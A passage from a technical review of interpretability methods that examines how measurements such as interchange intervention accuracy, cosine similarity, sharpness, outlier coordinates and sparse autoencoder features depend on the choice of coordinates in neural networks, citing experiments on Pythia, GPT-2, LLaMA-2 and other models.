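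The larger experiment used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification, in which the models complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned.

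With nonlinear maps, IIA reached 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. After training, only the 160-million and 410-million models could do the task. The 410-million model began to learn it around step 3,000, but the largest alignment map gave nearly perfect alignment at every checkpoint. Smaller nonlinear maps reached perfect alignment as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

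These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network already solves the task. They are possible because an alignment map affects the output only when the experimenter makes a swap. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel, and an untrained model gives its usual poor answer. After a swap, the inverse map can produce whatever activations lead the model to the right name. So a score of 100% can mean that the alignment map has learned the task while the model still can't do it.

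### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers made a similar argument long before anyone tested it on networks. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if any mapping from physical to computational states is allowed, almost everything computes. Suppose a simple automaton passes through the states P, Q, P, Q in four seconds. A rock also passes through four different physical states in four seconds, since its temperature and vibrations never repeat exactly. If we call the first and third states P and the others Q, the rock has run the automaton.

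The mapping covers only what the rock actually did, not what it would have done from a different starting state. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that, to implement a computation, an object needs a separate part for each component of the computation's state, and that these parts must affect one another as the computation requires, including in situations that never arise.

Sutter and colleagues' construction meets a version of these conditions. After the translation, each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinate, and every permitted swap has the right effect. The construction succeeds because the translation also determines what the parts are. Chalmers' reply works if something else fixes the parts in advance, such as the boundaries between a machine's components, but not if any invertible mixture of activations can count as a part.

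Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, though it is narrower in one respect. It applies only to networks that already produce the right outputs, so it doesn't imply that a rock can do arithmetic. It makes trivial the further claim about how the network produces those outputs, which is usually what people studying a network want to know.

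### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion about implementation. In their view, a causal explanation identifies what makes a difference and supports control, and an explanation that uses a complicated alignment map does both. Anyone with the map could set the algorithm's variables one at a time and get the outputs that the algorithm implies. Geiger and colleagues see no reason to ask for more if the aim is to explain one fixed table of inputs and outputs.

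We usually see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, including after further training. Tasks are also open-ended. If a child can do the matching task with shapes and faces, we may say that the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements. We would then expect the child to manage a pair of arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues argue that an explanation of this kind is good only if new inputs fit into the same algorithm. They are likely to fit if the algorithm's variables are "native" to the way the system works, and unlikely to fit if the variables exist only through an elaborate translation.

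They cite 2025 work in which linear alignment maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. They also suggest that people tend to propose simple algorithms, and that systems which generalise well may tend to learn them too.

To say that a network misrepresents something, we may also have to choose a simpler algorithm over the one that fits best. Suppose a network wrongly treats one particular pair of different faces as matching. The two-step algorithm fits its behaviour except on that pair. An algorithm with a special exception for the pair fits perfectly, but under that algorithm the network's internal variable stands for "matching, or this one pair", so the network has made no mistake. Which algorithm is simpler can itself depend on the vocabulary, as with "green" and "grue".

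### Is prediction a usable test?

The obvious way to apply this reply is to train an alignment map on some inputs and test it on others. Ordinary test data are not enough. Sutter and colleagues' untrained language models got their perfect scores on sentences that were not in the training set. But the test sentences could contain the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used completely different names for training and testing, even the complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps were still perfect and linear ones did reasonably well. The stricter test therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. (Geiger and colleagues describe the unrestricted maps as strikingly hard to learn, but that fits only some of these results, chiefly the copying algorithm.)

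Telling which of two algorithms a network uses is harder. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use a known algorithm to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where each letter stands for whether two vectors match. This formula is logically equivalent to "b and (a or c)", but the two have different intermediate variables. The researchers measured IIA in the second layer, where training had placed the formula's variables. With linear maps, a network trained to use the first formula had perfect IIA for that formula and about 75% for the second. A network trained to use the second had perfect IIA for its own formula and about 65% for the first. With nonlinear maps, both networks had perfect or almost perfect IIA for both formulas.

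These scores came from new inputs, so the wrong algorithm also passed an ordinary test of generalisation. The first formula's variables, "a and b" and "b and c", don't always determine b. If both are false, either b is false or a and c both are. An alignment map for the second formula has to distinguish these cases, so it must have used other traces of the input in the activations. The result resembles the one-step circuit, where a translation uses an idle variable. A test with a larger change in the inputs, like the one with new names, might have rejected the wrong formula, but the name experiment involved only one algorithm.

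Linear maps picked out the right formula here, but they are not a general solution. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps also find spurious variables. They can also miss real ones, as in a small recurrent network described by Geiger and colleagues, which was trained to repeat sequences and stores each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude. Geiger and colleagues accept that the right limits on alignment maps may differ between systems and tasks. Researchers who train probes have had a similar argument for years about how complex a probe may be. They have tried measuring how much a probe can memorise and penalising the length of its description, but Sutter and colleagues say the argument was never settled.

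A failed test can also be ambiguous. A child who fails with arrows may not be using the two-step algorithm, or may be using it only for familiar objects. Someone has to decide in advance which new inputs the algorithm should cover, and examining the network can't determine this.

New inputs can't distinguish the two matching circuits, because there are only 16 possible inputs and both circuits give the right answer on every one. Further learning does distinguish them. If we retrain the one-step circuit so that 0 followed by 1 in the first pair counts as a match, gradient descent will change D₂ but not D₁, because D₁ has no effect on the output. On the inputs 0, 1, 1, 1, D₁ is then still 0, but D₂ has gone from 0 to 1. The old translation makes B₂ equal to 1 only if D₁ and D₂ are equal, so B₂ is now 0. According to the translation, the second pair has stopped matching, although neither the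 pair nor the task's rule for it has changed. In a circuit that really worked in two steps, retraining could change B₁ without changing B₂.

Requiring a translation to predict further learning can therefore rule out one that passes every test on the finished system. It also rules out some changes of coordinates that preserve the network's function but alter its response to training, such as the change from 3·ReLU(2x) to 0.3·ReLU(20x). Rotations can meet the requirement when the next operation is linear. If we rotate a layer's activations and adjust the neighbouring weights to match, plain gradient descent keeps the two networks equivalent throughout training, because the gradient rotates with the weights. This supports limiting alignment maps to rotations, but the argument depends on the optimiser. Adam, a widely used alternative, scales the step for each weight separately, so the original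 and rotated networks generally stop being equivalent as they train.

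## Experiments that rewrite a trained network without changing its outputs

The theorems on architecture specify which rewritings preserve a network's outputs. An experimenter can apply one to a trained network, confirm that the predictions are identical, and see which measurements change. Any measurement that changes depends partly on the coordinates.

### Stretching a hidden layer

Cain inserted an invertible matrix and its inverse into two trained networks, the digit classifier mentioned earlier and a small convolutional network that sorts photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10) with 68% accuracy. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two images' activations changed by an average of 0.133 for the digits and 0.050 for the photographs.

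He also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, before and after the change. Researchers often use such lists to see which inputs a network represents similarly. To compare two lists, he divided the number of images that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one, a ratio known as the Jaccard overlap. It averaged about 0.72 in both experiments. For the digits, the paper concludes that roughly 28% of neighbours changed, apparently by subtracting 0.72 from 1. This estimate is probably too high. If two lists of ten share s images, their overlap is s/(20 − s), which equals 0.72 when s is about 8.4. So about 16% of the neighbours were new, if the overlap was similar for all images. The figure would reach 28% only if every image either kept all its neighbours or lost them all.

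These numbers depend on how unevenly the matrix stretches the space. In the CIFAR-10 network, Cain varied the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. At a ratio of 1, the matrix is a rotation and no cosine changes. At a ratio of 20, cosines changed by 0.08 on average, and 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour. Nothing in the design limits the ratio, so the experiments show that cosines can change but do not measure how far off they are in a typical network.

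Cain transformed the last hidden layer because the construction needs a linear next step, and that layer feeds a linear classifier. If the layer ends in a ReLU, its activations are never negative, but mixing them can produce negative numbers, which the original layer could not produce with any weights. The rewritten network then has an extra linear step, and ordinary training could not have produced it. Someone who thinks ReLU units have meaningful axes can therefore accept Cain's measurements and still deny that the two coordinate systems are equally good.

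### Cosine similarity in recommender systems

Sometimes training does not determine the coordinates. A recommender system may give each user and each film a vector, and predict the user's interest in the film from the dot product. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) compares two common training objectives for such models. Both favour accurate predictions, but the first penalises large entries in the product of the user and film matrices, while the second penalises large entries in each matrix separately. Under the first, we can triple one coordinate of every film vector and divide the same coordinate of every user vector by three without changing the predictions or the penalty. The second determines the vectors up to a rotation, so their cosines are unique.

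The first objective permits rescalings that produce absurd similarities. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are films, one rescaling makes all the film vectors perpendicular, so each film is similar only to itself. Another makes the similarity between two users depend only on their raw viewing records, not on anything the model learned. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Three moderate rescalings of one trained model gave very different similarities between the items.

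They claim only that the second objective gives a single set of similarities, not that those similarities are right. Earlier work found that the first objective predicts new data better, so using the second may make predictions worse. Their analysis covers linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but did not test any.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training without a length constraint. If training forces every film vector to have length one, the model can no longer stretch the axes. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't undo the stretch, which has already changed their directions. Steck and colleagues also blame the free scaling, and suggest training on cosine similarity as a remedy.

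Bouhsine's proof has a gap. Suppose there are only two films, with vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). We can stretch the first axis and shrink the second to get (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50). Both vectors still have length one, but their cosine similarity has risen from 0 to 0.5. With many films pointing in varied directions, no uneven stretch keeps every length at one, so requiring unit length should make the cosines unique for any realistic catalogue. But unique cosines need not reflect meaning, and Bouhsine reports no experiments testing whether they do.

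### Rotating whole language models

Many engineers who rewrite large language models for practical reasons use the rotations of the residual stream that *QuaRot* described. SliceGPT, a compression method from 2024, rotates the stream so that the first coordinates carry most of the variation, then deletes the last ones. The rotation does not change the model's outputs, but the deletion loses some information. SliceGPT removed about 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks.

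QuaRot uses rotation for quantisation, which means storing numbers in fewer bits. Language models often have a few coordinates with very large activations, and these outliers leave little precision for the others. Suppose we round each entry of the vector (14, 0.8) to a whole number of steps from −7 to 7, with the step size chosen so that the largest entry fits. Each step is then 2, and the vector becomes (14, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (9.3, 10.5), and the step size is 1.5. Rounding and rotating back gives (13.7, 1.1), so the small entry is no longer rounded to zero.

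SpinQuant, a later method, showed that copies of the same model with different random rotations can differ by up to 13 percentage points in accuracy after quantisation, even though they all compute the same function before it.

Huge values in one coordinate of the residual stream don't show that the coordinate has a special role, because a rotated model does the same computation with no such outlier. The original outlier is still a fact about the stored model and may reveal something about the optimiser that produced it. Because rotations preserve angles, rotating a language model without changing its outputs is not evidence against using cosine similarities to interpret its residual stream.

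### The dispute over flat minima

An older dispute concerned weights rather than activations. Since the 1990s, researchers have suggested that a network generalises well if training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. A common measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that rescaling a ReLU network can make almost any minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. For example, suppose the network c·ReLU(ax), with a = 2 and c = 3, has one training input x = 1, a target of 6, and half the squared error as its loss. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, is a² + c² at the minimum, so it rises from 13 to about 400 when the weights become a = 20 and c = 0.3. Measuring the volume of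 the low-loss region instead does not help, because the region extends endlessly along the curve ac = 6 and so has infinite volume. Dinh and colleagues proved that the same is true of every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers.

*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes such a rescaling, by a factor of five, in the middle of training. The rescaling did not change the function's prior, which is the probability that random weights would compute that function. But it made the gradients so large that further training could move the network to a different function.

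Dinh and colleagues also made an argument about changes of variable. If we describe a weight w by v = 10w, the second derivative of the loss falls by a factor of 100, because a step of one in v is only a tenth of a step in w. Kristiadi and colleagues answer that sharpness should be computed from G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian and G is the metric. G also falls by a factor of 100, so G⁻¹H stays the same.

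This reply doesn't remove the difference between 13 and 400, because rescaling moves the weights within one space, where the metric is the identity throughout. Kristiadi and colleagues leave such symmetries to future work. Others have proposed measures that agree at the two points:

| Measure of sharpness | Weights 2 and 3 | Weights 20 and 0.3 | Any weights with ac = 12, target 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
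| Trace of the Hessian | 13 | 400 | Depends on the weights |
| Trace after scaling each weight by its size | 72 | 72 | 288 |
| Smallest trace among all rescalings | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Equivalent weights merged, distance measured in ac | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equivalent weights merged, distance measured in log(ac) | 36 | 36 | 144 |

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) scales each weight by its size, and *Minimum sharpness* (2021) takes the smallest trace. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, merges all equivalent weights into one point before measuring. The measures in the last four rows are all invariant under rescaling, but when the function doubles, sharpness can quadruple, double or stay the same, depending on the measure. Even after merging equivalent weights, one has to choose a metric.

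Miyagawa proves that if stochastic gradient descent is stable at a minimum that fits the data exactly, the merged sharpness is at most twice the batch size divided by the learning rate. In a small ReLU network, all 11 stable settings met this bound. He also proves that low merged sharpness limits how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. However, this limit includes the size of the first-layer weights, so it still depends on which equivalent scaling of the network the analyst selects. For transformers, *Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) attributes the reported weak link between flatness and generalisation to the richer symmetries of attention, and redefines sharpness to account for them.

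Another candidate is the Fisher metric, which measures a change in the weights by its effect on the model's predicted probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) calls it the canonical choice, citing a uniqueness theorem. Kristiadi and colleagues object that every metric gives consistent results if one transforms it properly, so invariance alone is no reason to choose the Fisher metric. It also gives length zero to directions that don't change the predictions, so G has no inverse in networks with redundant weights. In the toy example with noise of variance one, the Fisher metric equals the Hessian at the minimum. If we ignore the zero-length direction, the sharpness is 1 for any function that fits the target, so this invariant measure can't distinguish between such functions.

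When a measurement changes under an output-preserving rewriting, it is therefore worth checking whether the measurement relies on an unstated metric. Cosine similarity, flatness and the "smallest edit" to an activation all do. A metric isn't always the cause, since a raw activation can change from 2 to 20 without one. Stating the metric also doesn't settle which one to use.

### Taking the metric from data, vocabulary or outputs

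Whitening derives its metric from the activations. It multiplies them by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, so that they vary equally in every direction. Applying an invertible matrix to the activations before whitening doesn't change the cosines afterwards, because the covariance changes along with the activations. In Cain's digits network, the variances along the covariance matrix's eigenvectors ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all within about 0.000006 of 1 afterwards.

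This confirms the arithmetic, but Cain did not test whether whitened similarities are easier to interpret. Whitening gives equal weight to the directions in which activations vary least and most. In this network, it stretches the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. If the weakest direction contains mostly noise, that noise then counts as much as the signal. The similarity between two inputs also depends on the dataset used to compute the covariance.

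In 2023 Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a "causal inner product" for language models, whose metric is the inverse covariance of the vocabulary's token vectors in the model's final step. They assume that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, should be perpendicular. This requirement leaves one free scale per dimension, which they set by convention.

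Their metric also converts the vector that promotes a concept into the one that measures it. In the stretched example from the start, these vectors were (1, 3) and (1, 1/3), and a metric that gives the second axis a weight of one ninth turns the first into the second. In LLaMA-2, most independent concepts came out nearly perpendicular, and adding a concept's vector mainly changed that concept. The second finding is better evidence, because even random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, typically with a cosine of about ±0.016.

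In a model that generates images, a pullback metric measures a small step in latent space by how much it changes the decoder's image. If the decoder outputs 10z, a step of 0.1 in z has length 1, and it still has length 1 if we store z³ instead of z. The metric therefore gives the same lengths even after a nonlinear change of coordinates. Georgios Arvanitidis, Lars Kai Hansen and Søren Hauberg reported in 2018 that it improved interpolation between images and clustering in latent space. But it assumes that we know how to measure differences between images. Dinh and colleagues point out that shifting an image by a few pixels can greatly change its pixel values, though it barely changes what the image shows. Using a hidden layer in place of the image doesn't solve the problem, because the metric then depends on that layer's coordinates, as Cain shows.

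Some evidence suggests that an explicit metric helps sparse autoencoders. Ordinary gradient descent learns rare features slowly because they seldom contribute to an update. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove that the Fisher metric can give rare and common features the same local learning rate. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, their method beat every alternative they tried, both at detecting concepts with single features and at changing one attribute without disturbing others. With 524,000 features, it matched an existing autoencoder at detecting concepts after training on about 6 million tokens, whereas the existing autoencoder was trained on 8 billion.

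The metric doesn't account for the whole improvement, because the method also replaces the usual one-pass encoder with repeated inference, which helps to separate overlapping features. Vafaii and colleagues' method still outperformed a baseline that infers repeatedly but trains its dictionary with Adam, though the two methods may differ in other ways. The Fisher metric comes from the autoencoder's own probability model. The method still weights reconstruction errors separately along each of the language model's axes, so rotating the activations could change the features it finds.

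### Fixing or removing coordinates in the model

A simpler convention for ReLU networks is to rescale each unit until its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. For example, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 both become 2.45. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* adds a penalty during training that pushes each unit towards this balance. At a learning rate of 0.02, the penalty stabilised training that was otherwise unstable. A weak penalty had almost no effect on validation error (0.516 against 0.517), and a strong one increased it.

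None of this tests interpretation. The balancing convention also depends on the units of the input. If we record x in centimetres instead of metres, the product of the weights must fall from 6 to 0.06 to keep the outputs the same. The balanced weights are then both 0.245, and for an input of one metre the hidden unit's activation is 24.5 instead of 2.45.

François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose doing without such coordinates. Their transformer would use dot products between tokens' vectors and products of weight matrices, such as the one that determines attention scores. Rotating the vectors preserves the dot products between tokens but stretching them does not, so the proposal still assumes a metric. The paper presents a mathematical framework and reports no experiments.

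In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) test whether fixing coordinates makes a network easier to read. They trained small attention-only transformers to classify a new point from labelled examples in the prompt. Reordering the features should not affect the answer, and renaming the classes should change only the label in the answer. The weights of an ordinary trained network show little sign of these symmetries, so the researchers randomly shuffled the feature coordinates and the class coordinates before each attention layer and undid the shuffle afterwards. The weights could have compensated for a fixed shuffle, but this one changed on every pass, so training favoured weights that treat all features alike and all classes alike.

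The resulting weight matrices were so regular that two numbers described each one fairly well. Lutz and colleagues inferred an algorithm from them. Each layer weights the examples by how similar their features are and whether their labels agree, then adds the weighted averages of the examples' features and labels to every point. This suggested that extra unlabelled examples should help, because they show where the clusters lie. When the team trained a new transformer on prompts with eight labelled examples, adding unlabelled ones raised its accuracy from about 75% to over 80%.

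The team trained the symmetrised networks separately, so they are not rewritings of the ordinary ones. Both kinds gave very similar predictions (R² above 0.98 after averaging over five training runs) and reacted similarly to changes in the point being classified. The extracted algorithm matched the ordinary networks' outputs fairly well, with an R² of about 0.9. Lutz and colleagues conclude that symmetrising preserves the learned algorithm, but networks with different internal steps can agree this closely. An ordinary network might use a method that treats the features unequally internally, and the shuffling would have prevented the symmetrised one from learning it. The approach also requires knowing the task's symmetries in advance, which is easy for synthetic points with seven interchangeable features and much harder for ordinary text.

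## Comparisons of separately trained networks

Even when an architecture doesn't determine the choice of coordinates, training may produce the same choice every time. To test this, researchers train the same network from several random starting points, called seeds, and look for the same internal variables in each copy.

### Matching units across seeds

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was an early attempt to compare separately trained networks. It paired their units one to one and also looked for groups of units that span similar spaces. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) later separated the question of whether a network's own axes have a special role in that network from the question of whether training finds the same axes each time.

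To test whether axes matter, they took a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 92% accuracy. They randomly rotated the first layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained the rest. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. If the choice of axes didn't matter, the later layers could have learned to compensate. Godfrey and colleagues proved that no matrix can undo a rotation made before a ReLU, and this experiment suggests that retraining doesn't compensate well for it either.

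Brown and colleagues tested whether training finds the same axes each time by pairing the units of two trained networks so that their activations varied together as closely as possible. Units matched about as well between two standard ResNet-20s as between two that were 32 times as wide. At every width except the narrowest, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. So the axes matter within each network, but many different sets work equally well.

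Successful weight averaging overstates how alike the units of two separately trained wide networks are, because wide networks seem to tolerate noise. Reordering the units before averaging often produces a network that works almost as well as the originals, which suggests that their units correspond. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging a trained network with random weights also does less damage as width increases. Brown and colleagues also made units match much better by giving two networks the same frozen early layers, but that agreement comes from the shared layers and not from the task.

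*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the axes of vision networks converge, even across different architectures and datasets. It tested whether units match better than they do after a random rotation. This is a much weaker condition than having the same units, so both results can be right.

### Axes made by the optimiser

The residual stream of a language model is a harder case, because the model's architecture gives little or no reason for any axis to be special. Yet some coordinates can hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

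The effect was measured with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. If the model's features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured value was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the same vectors were expressed in randomly rotated coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether LayerNorm caused the outliers by replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike, but the outliers persisted. They also considered rounding error, but rotating the trained model barely changed its loss. They then trained a model with one fixed rotation between the residual stream and every layer. It learned just as well, and the outliers appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for computing, not in the stream itself. When every read and write had its own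 rotation, the outliers almost disappeared, and the model again learned just as well. These results left the Adam optimiser as the main suspected cause, though Elhage and colleagues didn't test it directly.

Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (10, 0.1). Adam moves both by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is about (7.0, 7.1), and Adam again moves in the direction (1, 1). But that step is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would take the same step in both coordinate systems, along (10, 0.1) in the original one.

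In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Both models reached the same loss, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, so the difference isn't due to one model being worse. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD. They also built a version of Adam that tracks gradients in rotated coordinates, which removed the outliers without hurting performance.

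In larger models the optimiser seems to be only part of the cause of outlier activations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 361 with Muon, an optimiser that doesn't rescale the update to each weight separately. It fell to 0.04 only when they combined Muon with a single normalisation gain for all coordinates and a learned matrix that mixes the coordinates of the token embeddings. That model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, against 41.5 for the Adam model.

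Outliers therefore recur across language models even though the models don't need them. Researchers disagree about whether the outliers mean anything. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates don't correspond to any feature of the input, whereas *S2D* (2026) holds that the dominant directions carry meaning and only their extreme sizes are artefacts.

Outliers show that axes are special within a model, but not that the same information lies along them in different models. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested this on the residual streams of 12 models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026). They matched each unit of one model to the most similar unit of another on some sentences, then measured the correlation between the matched units on other sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation.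 The gap is tiny, but it appeared in every pair of models. The original axes also predicted human brain responses to sentences slightly better than rotated ones did.

The best rotation de Varda and colleagues found did much better than the original axes, so most of the shared structure doesn't lie along single coordinates. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of a unit's variation, which is little support for interpreting a coordinate on its own. In pairs of Pythia models, the gap between original and rotated axes grew from about 0.003 before training, which may be chance, to 0.014 at the end. de Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam lets some coordinates inherit the behaviour of feed-forward units, but they didn't compare optimisers.

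### Sparse autoencoders trained more than once

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find better variables than the network's own axes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which adds it to the reconstructed activations. They matched the features one to one, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector, and called a pair shared if both matchings produced it with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

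By this standard, two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When SAEs were trained with nine different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had good explanations in plain English, so any single run misses some interpretable features. The SAEs being compared were trained on the same network in the same coordinates, so a change of coordinates can't explain the mismatch, although the 0.7 threshold still depends on a choice of metric.

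The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features on GPT-2. In the larger SAE, 657 features (43%) had no close match in the smaller one, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

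Larger SAEs also merge features. Suppose an input always has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features and use two at a time, but a larger one can learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time, which the sparsity penalty favours. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a first one with 49,152 features. It split the feature for "Einstein" into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance, so the split is approximate, but the result suggests that neither a small nor a large dictionary gives the basic units.

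Features that fail to recur aren't just noise, however. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. With about 60 features active at a time, the type of SAE made a large difference:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
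|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total strength | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps the k strongest features) | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This ratio was chosen because unstable features are active less often. In this case, the variables that recur also matter more to the model, but establishing that required an intervention.

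Although individual unstable features seldom recur, together they span much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features pointed in general directions, and another 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is a smaller-scale version of the rotation problem, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

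They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable across seeds, but automatically generated explanations of the features could still score well. Checking other seeds can therefore reveal a failure that isn't apparent from a plausible explanation.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when few of its features pass a strict test like Paulo and Belrose's. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that, on Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features passed such a test. With 50 million training tokens, 29% passed.

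*PhysSAE* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from networks that solve physics equations. Matched features of different SAEs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the measured concentration of causal effects stayed stable. The paper concludes that this concentration is a property of the network, not the SAE. However, it compared features across SAE seeds and causal effects across network seeds, so the two results concern different sources of variation.

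Several groups have tried to make features more consistent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs with TopK SAEs. The average would be the same if half the features matched perfectly and the other half scored 0.6. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to free rescaling and to training the encoder and decoder independently, and reports much better agreement between seeds with its own method. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most often, and briefly retrained the result. This made the features more stable with almost no loss of explained variance.

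Consistency is easy to achieve and is not enough to show that a network computes with the directions a method finds. Principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, normally gives the same answer every time, whether or not the network uses those directions. The most stable SAEs in the table also explain the least variance. Consistency lets other researchers check claims about a method's features, but those claims still need other evidence.

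### What similarity scores ignore

To compare whole layers instead of single features, researchers often use a similarity score. Each score ignores certain differences by design. Suppose one network represents four inputs as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second network stretches the second axis threefold, and a third rotates the first network's space by 45 degrees:

| Score | Stretched copy | Rotated copy | Differences it ignores |
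|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | 1 | 1 | Any invertible linear map |
| Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) | 0.78 | 1 | Rotation, reflection, overall scale |
| Procrustes, after equalising overall size | 0.89 | 1 | Rotation, reflection, overall scale |
| Correlation of best-matched units | 1 | 0.71 | Reordering and rescaling of units |

CCA finds weighted sums of units in each network that correlate as strongly as possible across the two networks. CKA measures the similarity between every pair of inputs within each network, then compares those similarities across networks. Procrustes rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible. A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations are the same except for differences the score ignores. It supports a claim about single units only if the score is sensitive to rotation, and none of these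 three is.

High scores can also come from having too few inputs. If each network has at least as many units as there are inputs, CCA generally gives any two networks a score of 1, even if they are unrelated. For two unrelated sets of random activations with d units and n inputs, the usual formula for linear CKA gives about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, the score is about 0.5 for 1,000 units and 0.8 for 4,000. Corrected formulas remove most of this bias. The rewritings that Theiss and colleagues studied can also lower scores, so low scores are no more reliable as evidence than high ones.

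### Do large models converge?

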